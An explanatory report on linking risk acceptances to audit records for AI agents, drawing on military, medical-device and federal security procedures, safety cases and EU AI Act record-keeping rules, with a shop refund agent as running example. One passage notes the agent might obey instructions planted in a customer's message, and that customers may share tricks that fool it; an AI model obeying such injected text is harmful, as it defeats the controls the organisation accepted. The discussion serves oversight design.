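# Traceability and documentation of AI agent decisions: linking risk acceptances to audit records

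## What is a risk acceptance, and what does it mean to trace a decision?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that act on other systems, for example to query a database, send an email, change a file or move money. An organisation that uses an agent can make accidents rarer but seldom impossible, so someone decides that the remaining risk is tolerable and lets the agent run. This decision is called a risk acceptance. Traceability means that a later reader can start from something the agent did and find the risk acceptance behind it, the person who made it and the safeguards they relied on. The reader should also be able to start from the risk acceptance and find everything the agent did under it.

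Both risk acceptances and audit logs are older than AI agents. Safety engineers have long kept registers of dangers and of who accepted them, and computer security has had audit logs for decades. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, identifies an important difference between agents and earlier generative AI, which is that agents can act directly on the systems they connect to. An agent's mistaken payment therefore goes through without a person having to act on it first, as they would with a chatbot's bad answer.

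### The vocabulary, in one case

Suppose an online shop gives an agent access to its order system and lets it issue refunds. A customer writes that a mug arrived broken, and the agent looks up the order and issues a refund.

A **hazard** is a condition that could lead to harm. Here the agent has little to go on besides the customer's word, so a customer who lies convincingly can get a refund the shop does not owe. A **hazard control** is a measure meant to make a hazard less likely or its harm smaller. The shop caps the agent's refunds at €100 and sends larger ones to staff, and the refund tool rejects a second refund on the same order.

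**Residual risk** is the risk that remains once the hazard controls are in place. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in nearly the same words. In the shop, a customer who lies can still get up to €100 per order. If the agent issues 200 refunds a day and one in 50 goes to somebody with no claim to it, the shop loses at most €400 a day on four wrong refunds. That figure depends on the cap and on the one-in-50 rate, which is a guess. Without the cap, each of those four refunds could be as large as the order. Residual risk always depends on which controls are in place, so a statement of it means little without a list of them.

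A **risk acceptance** is a decision by someone with authority to proceed despite a stated residual risk. For example, the head of customer service signs a page agreeing to run the refund agent for six months with a likely loss of up to €400 a day. The signed page is the acceptance record, and signing it does not reduce the risk. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a paper on what decision records must preserve, describes how people read status words too broadly once the reasoning behind them is missing. They take "accepted" to mean "true" and "released" to mean "cleared for any use". "Risk accepted" can be misread as "safe" in the same way.

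A shop can also take on the risk by default, without anyone signing anything. If an engineer connects the refund tool and no one objects, the shop runs the same risk but has no name or reason on record.

An **audit record** is a stored entry about one event. NIST's *An Introduction to Computer Security* says the entry should specify when the event occurred, the user ID, the program or command, and the result. For the mug, the entry would list 14:02, the refund agent, the refund tool with order 4417 and €80, and success. An **audit trail** is an ordered set of audit records from which somebody can reconstruct events. One definition in NIST's glossary entry for *audit trail* requires the record to be "sufficient" for this purpose, which is a demanding standard. A list of refunds without the messages the agent had read would fall short, because it would show little beyond where the money went.

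Sources define "audit trail" differently. TechTarget, a trade publication, uses it for what happened, when and through whom, and uses "decision trail" for the evidence available, what the human reviewer saw, which rule applied and who owned the decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) includes approvals and waivers in the audit trail, alongside technical events. The wider sense suits agents better because an approval is also an event, and it matters whether it came before or after the action it covers, such as a refund.

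The last term, **trace link**, comes from engineering and means a stored, checkable connection between two records. *Software Traceability in the Automotive Domain* (Maro, Steghöfer and Staron, 2018) explains that car makers must comply with safety standards that require them to be able to relate development artifacts to one another. Engineers follow the links in both directions. According to NASA's software handbook, tracing upward from code to requirements catches functions that nobody asked for, and tracing downward catches requirements that nobody built. Machine learning tends to increase what engineers need to link. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study with 19 participants, reports that trace links used to connect requirements and safety goals and now also need to reach driving scenarios, datasets and models.

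In the shop, the audit record of the €80 refund would include the identifier of the risk acceptance the agent was running under. The acceptance would list the cap, and that entry would point to the setting in the refund tool that enforces the cap. An email saying "as agreed in March" is not a trace link, because nobody can check mechanically what it refers to.

### Decisions about the agent and decisions by the agent

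People make decisions about the agent, such as deploying it, widening its permissions, or switching off a safeguard. The shop might raise the cap to €250, or turn off the block on second refunds in December because it keeps rejecting customers whose orders arrived in two parcels. The agent also makes its own decisions, such as calling a tool, deleting a file, or refunding a customer. Calling these "decisions" means only that the model's output selected one action when others were available. People make few decisions about the agent, and make them slowly, while the agent makes hundreds a day, each using a permission that some person granted.

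Some cases are hard to classify. When a staff member clicks "approve" on a €140 refund, a person has made a decision, but it covers only one action, and the log usually records the click without a reason.

Decisions about the agent are mostly recorded in documents, such as meeting minutes, change tickets, risk registers and email, while the agent's own decisions are recorded in logs. Different teams keep these records in different software and seldom link them. Ojewale and colleagues describe an invented case similar to the refund agent. A bank's risk committee approves a base model and a training dataset for a mortgage assistant. Engineers set its prompts and release it to some customers. Months later, a loan officer reports that a customer followed its guidance towards an unsuitable mortgage. The reviewers need to know which version was live, with which prompts, who approved that release,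 and whether anyone applied an emergency fix and on whose authority. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many current deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads.

Linking a risk acceptance to a log requires an identifier that appears in both, even if the records are stored in one place. The shop accepted the risk of an agent with a particular model version, instructions and tools. If the log identifies the agent only as "refund-agent, production" and somebody has since rewritten the instructions, the acceptance and the log may refer to different agents with the same name. A content-addressed identifier, which is a short code computed from the agent's configuration, avoids this because any change to the configuration produces a different code.

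Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software and running AI models and agents. Each cell in the survey was graded twice, the second time blind. None of the 47 platforms recorded a content-addressed identity for an agent's full configuration by default. On 16 of the 27 platforms for models and agents, the default was a version number, which can stay the same when the thing it labels changes. The paper opens with a real pipeline in which the identity field was empty in all fourteen evidence records behind a release. These findings are indirect evidence that organisations seldom link risk acceptances to audit records. The survey covers only what platforms record by default, and a customer could add the missing identifier. Azarang also concedes that an ordinary code fingerprint is enough where the model version, instructions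 and tools are all fixed in the source code.

### Why a model card is not an audit trail

An organisation can publish a lot about its AI systems and still be unable to trace a particular decision. A model card is a short document describing a model's intended uses, test results and known limits, and datasheets do something similar for datasets. Ojewale and colleagues call such documents curated and static, meaning that somebody compiles them, usually by hand, to summarise a system at the point of release. Even a fully accurate model card may not show which version was live at 14:02, or who had turned off the block on second refunds.

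Model cards serve a different purpose, so this is not a criticism of them. In Brandes's scheme, a decision record cites documents like these as evidence. The head of customer service might well have relied on the model card's test results when signing, so a trace link from the acceptance to that edition of the card would be useful.

A risk acceptance record is a snapshot. It becomes part of an audit trail when it has a date and links to related records, and when the organization keeps the old version after signing a new one.

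### Four questions

A working trace lets a reader answer four questions about any decision of either kind: what was done, under whose authority, why, and which hazard controls it relied on. For the shop, the answers might be as follows.

| Question | A refund by the agent | A later decision to raise the cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What was done? | The agent returned €80 on order 4417 at 14:02 | The shop raised the cap from €100 to €250 on 3 March |
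| Under whose authority? | The head of customer service, who let the agent refund up to the cap | The finance director, who controls spending limits |
| For what reason? | The customer sent a photo of a broken mug, and shop policy covers breakages | Staff were losing two hours a day to refunds just over the cap |
| Relying on which hazard controls? | The €100 cap and the block on second refunds, both active at 14:02 | The €250 cap, the block on second refunds, and a new weekly check of a sample |

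The first three have a close precedent in *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other embodied agents. One of its measures is whether a system leaves a sufficient trace of "what happened, why, and under whose authority". It gives the example of a failure where nobody can identify who authorised an action.

Authority gets harder to trace when agents pass work to each other. If the support agent asks a second agent to inspect the photo and a third to make the payment, the payment log shows that the third agent had valid credentials but doesn't link the payment to the head of customer service. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) therefore calls for a trace across the whole workflow: who started it and with what permissions, which agent delegated what to which, who accessed what, and which results went into the final output. Logs of individual calls don't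 provide this. A reviewer should also be able to judge whether the accesses taken together stayed within policy, because five thousand refunds in one night could violate it even if each is under the cap.

"For what reason" covers two questions, how the decision came about (the agent had a photo of a broken mug) and what makes it acceptable (the policy covers breakages). Brandes adopts this distinction from Henin and Le Métayer, who write on algorithmic decision systems, and from Tajouri and colleagues, who developed it, and wants the record to include the evidence for the first and the rule and authority for the second. Some evidence suggests that the justification is the part that goes missing. Brandes looked at 25 statements of reasons, each from a different online platform, in an EU database of decisions to restrict content. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under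 the rule, and on a stricter reading the number was 24. The sample is small, a language model did the coding with Brandes checking it, and content moderation differs from refunds. Still, the whole purpose of these statements was to give reasons. For an agent, the obvious place to look for reasons is the text the model writes before it acts, though that text may not show the real cause of the action.

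The question about hazard controls is the one that ties an action to a risk acceptance. *EmbodiedGovBench* covers something close to it, namely which policy check was applied and whether there was an override. For example, a second refund on order 4417, issued in December while the block was off, has an audit record with the same fields as any other, all properly filled in. But the head of customer service accepted a risk that assumed the block was working, so nobody with authority has accepted the risk of issuing refunds without it. A reader can see that only if the trace includes the state of the controls at the time.

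### What tracing is for

The most familiar reason to trace a decision is investigation. The NIST handbook describes using audit trails to establish how, when and why normal operations stopped, and to distinguish operator errors, where the system may have done exactly as instructed, from errors the system created. With agents, it is also possible that the agent stayed within its permissions but the permissions themselves were a mistake. An investigator can't determine this from the log alone and has to trace the logged action back to the decision that granted the permissions.

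For prevention, the handbook relies on deterrence, since users are less likely to get round a security policy if they know that a log will record their actions. This argument assumes that users fear losing their jobs, so it applies more easily to the manager who signs an acceptance than to the agent. Azarang proposes a more mechanical kind of prevention, which is to check the records before a release and block the release if, for example, the test evidence belongs to a different configuration from the one about to go live.

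People learn by comparing what they expected with what happened. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) argues that organisations can find failure points and make a repeat less likely by keeping journals of agent decisions alongside the human approvals and overrides. In its risk acceptance, the shop guessed that one refund in 50 would be wrong. If checking the trail against a sample of complaints suggests one in ten, the expected ceiling on losses rises from €400 to €2,000 a day, and the person who signed the acceptance should be told.

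Keeping records can also change the behaviour being recorded. Brandes cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 practitioners on record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who noticed a change in their organisation called it positive, but some described colleagues adjusting the timing and content of records, putting events into favourable categories, or falsifying entries.

Accountability is the reason people mention most for tracing decisions, but it is also where records alone achieve least. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that traceability is the working principle behind accountability. He says that tracing a system requires establishing how it worked, how people created it and for what purpose, and connecting the records of its construction and behaviour to the goals of governance. This is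 roughly what linking documents to logs involves.

*Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) describes accountability as a relationship in which one party must answer to another. Even when the records are about a machine, the party that answers must be a person or an organisation, because it must be able to bear responsibility. Records that are "ignored, unseen, or simply not acted upon" do little for accountability. Similarly, according to the NIST handbook, even the best audit trail is of limited value without timely review.

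Kroll's main example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself shortly after launch in 1996, with direct losses of about $370 million. A subroutine crashed when a number was too large for the format it was being converted to. The rocket didn't need the subroutine after liftoff, but the engineers had left it running in case of a launch delay. The inquiry board could trace the mechanical failure step by step, and found behind it a design decision whose implications nobody had fully analysed. The board spread the responsibility across programmers, requirements engineers, testers and managers, so no individual or team answered for it directly. Kroll doesn't see this as simply a failure of accountability, because the European Space Agency did answer for the loss and had the power to change how its engineers worked.

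For the refund agent, the equivalent is someone who sees the audit trail while the agent is still issuing refunds and can lower the cap, suspend the agent or withdraw the risk acceptance.

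## How do safety-critical industries tie an accepted risk to its evidence?

Defence, medicine and government computing all have written procedures for linking a signature to the risk it covers. These procedures were developed for equipment and software that behave the same way until somebody changes them, so some steps suit an AI agent better than others.

### How the size of a risk decides who signs

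The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, uses the level of a risk to determine who signs for it. The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is Change 1 to the same revision. According to slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by 2024, and a revision F was possible. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement to its safety rules, still cites revision E.

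Under the 2012 text, engineers first give each hazard a severity category, based on the harm it could do. A catastrophic hazard could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. A critical one could leave someone with a permanent partial disability or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could make someone miss a day or more of work or cost at least $100,000, and anything smaller is negligible. Each category also has a level of environmental damage. Engineers then choose a probability level, and the two together give the risk level.

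| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A separate instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), specifies who may accept each level of risk. The program manager may accept medium and low risks, serious risks go to someone at the level of program executive officer, and high risks go to the acquisition executive. A representative of the system's users must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The standard puts this representative at the same level as the person accepting the risk, which makes an objection harder to dismiss.

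Suppose the army is buying powered loading arms for its depots, and an arm can swing while a technician is within reach. The technician could permanently lose the use of a hand, so the severity is critical. Records from an older model show three such injuries for every 1,000 arms over their working lives. The example bands in the standard's appendix class a rate from one in 1,000 up to one in 100 as occasional. A critical, occasional hazard is a serious risk, which the program manager can't accept.

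The manager therefore wants to reduce the risk. The standard lists the options from most to least effective: remove the hazard by choosing a different design, alter the design to reduce the risk, add an engineered safety feature, add a warning device, or rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Engineers should avoid using the last group alone against a critical or catastrophic hazard. The project chooses a light curtain that cuts power when someone steps into the arm's path. In tests it misses one entry in 50, which lowers the expected rate to six injuries per 100,000 arms. That rate counts as remote, which makes the risk medium, so the program manager may sign.

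The manager's acceptance is valid only as long as the estimate holds. If dust in the depots later makes the curtain miss every second entry, the rate rises to 1.5 per 1,000, the risk is serious again, and the decision returns to the executive officer.

The choice of unit can affect the risk level as much as the light curtain does. The appendix allows engineers to count mishaps per item lifetime, per flight hour, per firing or per year. If each arm runs for 10,000 hours, the original three injuries per 1,000 lifetimes become three per ten million hours. That rate falls in the "improbable" category, so the risk would be medium even without a light curtain. The standard requires programs to document their numerical definitions of probability, so a reviewer can at least see which unit a program chose.

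All of this goes into a hazard tracking system, the standard's version of a hazard log. When a contract includes the standard's optional task on hazard tracking, each entry covers the hazard and its causes, the risk before and after mitigation, the method of checking each control, and the hardware design or software release it applies to. It also gives the title and organisation of whoever accepted the risk, the date, and the location of the signed document. A running log records every change to the entry. Separately, the government must receive the system configuration and the documents supporting each acceptance, which stay on file for the life of the system. A reader years later can therefore find both the signed acceptance and the documents it was based on.

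### What has to be traceable for each hazard

Manufacturers of medical devices follow ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), which requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify what level is acceptable. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, van Vroonhoven, who convened the working group behind the standard, explains that the criteria belong in the plan so that the manufacturer has them before it judges the remaining risks. He also warns that a coloured risk chart doesn't amount to criteria by itself.

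The manufacturer keeps a risk management file for the device. The guide *Risk management file vs risk management report* quotes the central requirement, clause 4.5. For every hazard the manufacturer has identified, a reader must be able to trace through the file how the manufacturer analysed and evaluated the risk, how it put the controls in place and checked them, and what it concluded about the risk that was left. According to van Vroonhoven, the purpose is completeness, meaning that the manufacturer has dealt with every hazard and adequately controlled every risk.

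For a pump that feeds a drug into a patient's vein, one hazard is an overdose, which could happen if a nurse types 100 instead of the prescribed 10. In the risk analysis, the manufacturer estimates how often this happens and how badly it could hurt someone. In the evaluation, it compares that estimate with the criteria for acceptable risk. The control is a maximum rate for each drug, and the manufacturer must verify both that the limit is in the pump and that it works. The remaining risk includes smaller errors, such as typing 20, which may stay under the limit. If any of these links is missing, a reviewer can see which hazard it belongs to.

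The file doesn't have to contain all these documents, as long as it has references that lead to them. *What are the Risk Management Documentation Requirements of ISO 14971?*, by the compliance software vendor Greenlight Guru, quotes an annex that explains traceability in terms of where the manufacturer can find the information. References matter for AI agents because their logs are too large to paste into a risk file.

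The ISO standard does not cover decisions about whether to use the device in a particular clinical procedure. The manufacturer accepts the pump's residual risk for its intended use, and the doctor weighs risk against benefit for the individual patient. This split resembles the one between decisions about an agent and the agent's own decisions, except that the agent does not have a doctor's training or licence, and often nobody reviews its choice at the time.

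In England, the standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys it. The manufacturer and the deploying organisation must each keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case report. A typical log entry might record that a prescribing system can show the wrong patient's allergies after a user switches between two open records. The entry also lists the possible causes, the clinical effect, existing controls, a risk rating, any further controls, and a second rating for the remaining risk.

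Each organisation also appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a clinician with current professional registration and knowledge of risk management. Requiring a clinician makes sense because a programmer can estimate how often the allergy list will be wrong but may not know what a nurse would do with it. The officer makes sure people follow the process, and reviews and signs off the safety documents. Senior management must provide the staff and money.

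The hospital needs its own log because some controls exist only there. For example, the supplier might count as a control an instruction that users confirm the patient's name before prescribing. Unless the hospital trains its staff to do this, the risk on the ward is higher than the supplier's residual risk rating. Companies that buy an agent from a vendor and connect it to their own tools have the same problem.

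### Accepting a whole system at once

US federal agencies need an authorisation to operate before they run an information system. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) describes the procedure. Staff categorise the system by how much damage a security failure would do, select security and privacy controls to match, implement them, and have an assessor test them. The results go to an authorising official, who decides whether to accept the risk on the agency's behalf and must be a senior government official, not a contractor.

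The official receives the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports, and a plan of action and milestones. The plan of action and milestones lists known weaknesses that the agency hasn't fixed, with the work, resources and due dates for each. An entry might record that nobody reviews the administrators' logs and that the fix needs a part-time analyst, who starts in June. The official can approve the system with this weakness still open. The decision document sets out the terms of the approval, either an end date or a schedule for renewed review, and the events that would reopen the decision sooner.

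In the military procedure, the executive officer who accepts the loading arm's risk accepts a single hazard, whereas the authorising official accepts all the risk that remains in the system, including the combined effect of the open weaknesses. Considering the weaknesses together is realistic, because an attacker can combine two minor ones, but it links the acceptance to its evidence less precisely. A finding such as "nobody reviews the logs" describes a missing control rather than a hazard, so the official can't tell from it who could be harmed or how badly. Staff can also add an agent to an approved system under the existing authorisation if they treat it as a routine software change.

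### What a safety case adds to a list of hazards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim about the whole system and splits it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test result, an analysis or a record to support it. The argument is the explanation of why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. Engineers often draw this as a tree. Goal Structuring Notation, which Tim Kelly and colleagues developed at the University of York, has separate symbols for claims, the strategy that splits a claim, evidence, and the context and assumptions in which a claim holds.

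The refund agent shows the difference from a list. The shop's hazard log has a row for dishonest customers and gives two controls, the €100 cap and the block on second refunds. In a safety case, the top claim would be that wrong refunds cost the shop no more than €400 a day. This needs three smaller claims, because €400 is the product of three numbers:

- No refund exceeds €100. The evidence is a test in which the tool refuses €100.01, plus the current setting.
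- At most one refund in 50 is wrong. The evidence would be a sample that staff have checked by hand, and so far the shop has only a guess.
- The agent issues at most 200 refunds a day. There is no evidence for this, because no control limits the number.

The third gap appears only when somebody has to explain why the controls add up to €400. The hazard log doesn't show it, because every row has a working control. The shop can add a daily limit, or the head of customer service can knowingly accept the risk without one.

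The safety argument can also mislead. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has objected that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A British inquiry criticised the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft that exploded over Afghanistan in 2006. A weak inference may be harder to spot in a tidy argument tree than in a plain list. The usual safeguard is an independent reviewer who looks for the claim that fails, and who needs trace links from each claim to the actual test result.

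### Do trace links help?

The best experimental evidence on traceability comes from software maintenance. In *Do Developers Benefit from Requirements Traceability When Evolving and Maintaining a Software System?*, Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed (2015) gave 71 people real maintenance tasks from two existing projects. Each person did half the tasks with links from requirements to code and half without. With the links, they were on average 24% faster and produced 50% more correct solutions. In an earlier version of the experiment, 52 people were 21% faster with the links and produced 60% more correct solutions.

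These effects are large, and comparing each participant with themselves removes much of the noise from differences in skill. But the participants only sketched their solutions on paper and didn't have to get them running. They also used links prepared by someone else, so the experiment didn't measure the effort of creating links or keeping them current. An investigator reading an agent's log has a related problem, finding the few relevant records among thousands, but nobody in the experiment traced an action to a risk acceptance.

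*Preventing Defects* (Rempel and Mäder, 2017) measured how complete the trace links were in 24 medium to large open-source projects and used regression to relate completeness to the number of defects. More complete links were associated with a lower expected defect rate. Rempel and Mäder attribute this to traceability, which may be partly right, but careful teams probably both keep better links and write better code. Open-source projects also have no regulator requiring the links, so their teams may keep them for different reasons than a medical device company does.

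Legal or commercial pressure to keep links doesn't guarantee that they exist. *Mind the Gap* (2014), by Rempel, Mäder and colleagues, examined seven safety-critical software projects, comparing the kinds of documents that the applicable guidelines required to be linked with the projects' data. None of the seven fully conformed. Seven projects are too few to estimate how common the problem is across an industry, but they show that a trace requirement needs a check that the links exist. A program can do much of that check.

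### Where an AI agent strains the methods

All of these procedures assume that the running system is the one somebody approved. The military standard handles change by linking hazards and controls to particular hardware designs and software releases. An agent's behavior can change without a new release, because its actions depend on what it reads. For example, the refund agent might treat text in a customer's message as an instruction and do something it never did in testing. The fingerprint of its configuration would stay the same. The acceptance therefore has to cover the sources the agent may read from as well as its model, instructions and tools.

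The agent's instructions are also a weaker control than they look. A line in the prompt telling the agent never to refund more than €100 works only if the model complies, so it would sit at the bottom of the military ranking, with procedures and training. A cap inside the refund tool is an engineered feature and holds whatever the model produces. If a hazard log lists both as "€100 limit", readers can't tell which control is in place.

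The second assumption is that the hazard list is complete enough to work from. Clause 4.5 requires traceability for each identified hazard, so even perfect links don't cover a hazard that nobody identified. Engineers usually find hazards by studying the intended use and the accident history of similar products. This suits a pump, which has a narrow intended use and many predecessors, but an agent with access to email, files and a payment tool can combine them in ways its owner didn't think of. If the refund agent emails one customer's address to another, a log written around refunds has no row for it.

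The shop can't list everything the agent might do, but it can list the tools the agent has permission to use and consider the worst use of each, alone and in combination. It can also find gaps by starting from each action in the audit records and looking for the matching hazard, control or acceptance. If an email the agent sent matches none of these, the hazard log is probably missing a row.

The third problem is estimating failure rates, which was difficult for software long before AI. The Department of Defense standard rejects the usual method for software, on the grounds that the failure probability of a software function is hard to determine and can't be based on historical data. Failure rates are in one respect easier to estimate for agents, because agents act so often. Suppose the shop worries that the agent will send a refund to the wrong person's account. If the true error rate is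 p, the chance of seeing no such error in n independent refunds is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the shop needs about 3,000 refunds without an error, which takes 15 days at 200 a day. For one in a million, the upper limit of the "improbable" level, it needs about three million, which takes about 41 years.

Even the 15-day result holds only for the same configuration and mix of customers, so a new model version restarts the count. Wrong refunds are also unlikely to be independent, because a trick that fools the agent once will probably fool it again, and customers share tricks. If an estimate assumes independence, 5,000 wrong refunds of €100 in one night, a loss of €500,000, will look practically impossible.

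The military standard bases its assessment of software on how much control the software has and how bad the result could be, instead of on a probability. Software is "autonomous" if nobody can step in before the harm, and "semi-autonomous" if an independent safeguard has time to intervene. These categories concern control over hardware, but they apply fairly well to an agent with a payment tool. Holding each payment for an hour, with a separate check that can cancel it, would move the agent from autonomous to semi-autonomous. The category and the severity determine how much analysis and testing the software needs. For autonomous software that could do critical or catastrophic harm, this includes analysis of the code.

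Engineers can't review a large language model line by line as they would ordinary code, because its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights. If the required analysis is incomplete, the standard has the program record the software's contribution to risk as high, and the program manager must either pay for the analysis or prepare a formal acceptance of a high risk. Applied literally to an agent of this class, the rule would send the decision to the acquisition executive, however well the agent had done in tests.

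## What must be recorded and signed under laws, standards and company policies?

A US military program manager can tell from the risk level whether to sign a risk acceptance or pass the decision to someone more senior. A company that buys an AI agent usually has no such rule. Several laws and policies require the company, or the developer of the model it uses, to keep records about risk. They differ on whether anyone has to sign, how long the records must be kept and who can demand to see them.

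### Who the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest record-keeping duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these serve a purpose listed in an annex to the Act, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Others form part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The refund agent fits neither category, so the shop could run it without keeping the records required for high-risk systems, whereas an agent that ranks the shop's job applicants would be high-risk.

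The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If the shop buys the hiring agent, the vendor is the provider and the shop is the deployer. If the shop builds the agent itself, the shop is both provider and deployer.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Guides written before the change still give 2 August 2026. The legislators said they delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national bodies for assessing systems were both late.

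A system already on the market at the start date is exempt from the Act's rules until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a vendor releases a hiring agent in November 2027 and replaces the underlying model a year later, the rules then apply if the replacement was a significant design change. The vendor will struggle to argue either way without a dated record of what it changed.

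### An acceptable risk with no signature

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to run a documented risk management system for as long as the AI system is in use. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, adopt measures against them, and revisit the analysis as data from real use comes in. It must also test the AI system before release against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance.

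The provision closest to a risk acceptance is in the fifth paragraph. As the AI Act Explorer reproduces it, the residual risk "associated with each hazard" and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Like the medical device standard ISO 14971, it requires a judgement on every hazard as well as on the whole. The article does not specify which person or rank makes the judgement, and it does not require a signature, an expiry date or a statement of who could have refused.

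One hazard is that the hiring agent ranks people lower because of a gap in their employment. The vendor might test it on pairs of applications that differ only in the gap, find a small remaining difference in rank, and call that acceptable. Article 9 obliges the vendor to document this process, but the vendor could comply by writing that the difference "was judged acceptable", without naming who judged it.

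The Act does require signatures elsewhere. Article 11 requires technical documentation that lets authorities assess whether the system complies. Under the annex listing its contents, this documentation must include a description of the risk management system, as well as test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must also sign a declaration of conformity that gives the signatory's name and function. An inspector could therefore find out who signed the test results and the claim of compliance, but not who decided that the remaining risk was tolerable. The provider's quality management system must set out the responsibilities of managers and staff, so a careful company would name that person there.

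Small and medium-sized companies may give the required elements on a simplified form, which certification bodies must accept. The 2026 regulation extended this option to the somewhat larger "small mid-caps". The European Commission has to design the form and could easily add a box for the name of whoever accepted the residual risk.

A company that uses an agent can also become responsible for the provider's documentation. If the shop sets a general office agent to ranking applicants, it changes the agent's purpose to a high-risk one and becomes its provider. Under the amended Article 25, the original vendor must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. That duty doesn't apply if the vendor has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and a cautious vendor of general-purpose agents has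 good reason to include such a clause in its terms. The shop would then have to rely on a separate paragraph, which requires a provider and the suppliers of its models, tools and components to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs.

### Ten years for the documents, six months for the logs

*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. For most systems, it lists the purposes logs must serve rather than the fields they must contain. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. A log could arguably meet this wording without recording the agent's exact configuration, and it certainly need not record who accepted which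 risk.

The Act requires documentation to be kept much longer than logs. According to *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, the provider must keep the technical documentation, quality management documents, declaration of conformity and any decisions by outside certifiers available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The same period covers the risk management description, which is part of the technical documentation. Logs must be kept for at least six months, by the provider under Article 19 and by the deployer according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

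Suppose the hiring agent goes on sale on 10 January 2028 and rejects an applicant on 1 March. The shop may be free to delete the log of that rejection on 1 September, but the vendor must keep its reasons for judging the residual risk acceptable on file until January 2038. If the applicant's lawyer writes in October, an authority can still read why the vendor expected few unfair rejections, but may be unable to find out what the agent did in this case.

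Both articles require logs to be kept for at least six months and for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. For hiring, a longer period seems easier to defend, because a dispute can begin more than six months after a rejection. Data protection law limits how long the logs can be kept, because they are full of personal information that companies may not keep longer than they need it. The Act leaves the choice of period to the company, and whoever accepts the risk would do well to specify it in the risk acceptance.

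The duty also covers only logs under the company's control. The vendor, the cloud host and the owner of every tool the agent called may hold other records of its activity, but the Act doesn't oblige the company to collect them.

Besides keeping logs, deployers must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams tend to offer an organisational chart as proof. It argues that the evidence should instead name the reviewer, state what that person may decide, when they must intervene and how they escalate, and record what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This is an adviser's interpretation of the duty. The legal article does not list these items, although a deployer would struggle to show that a reviewer had "authority" without something like them.

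Article 26 contains one firm review trigger, an event that obliges someone to reconsider a risk acceptance. If the shop has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the authority without undue delay. This duty applies whether or not anyone signed a risk acceptance.

### Who may inspect

National market surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The European Commission's AI Office supervises some AI systems directly, including those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. It would usually supervise an agent sold by the company that developed the agent's model.

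The 2026 regulation gives the AI Office wide powers over the systems it supervises. Its officials may enter business premises, examine and copy records in any medium, question staff and record the answers, and seal records during an inspection. The Office can order a company to give access to a system, explain it, and keep all data and documents the Office needs to assess compliance. If a company does not comply, the Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

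Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. This may matter more for the hiring agent than the AI Office's powers, because a complaint about the agent is likely to be about discrimination.

The European Parliament and Council set a five-year limitation period on the AI Office's power to impose penalties, starting when the infringement occurs or, if it continues, when it ends. A log kept for only the six-month minimum could be gone for four and a half of those years. The power to order retention helps only if the data still exists when the order arrives.

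### Police searches, the nearest thing to a required link

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes searching recorded camera footage for a suspect's face. Police must request authorisation for such a search from a judicial authority, or an administrative authority subject to judicial review, beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Police must record each use in the police file, which the market surveillance and data protection authorities can request.

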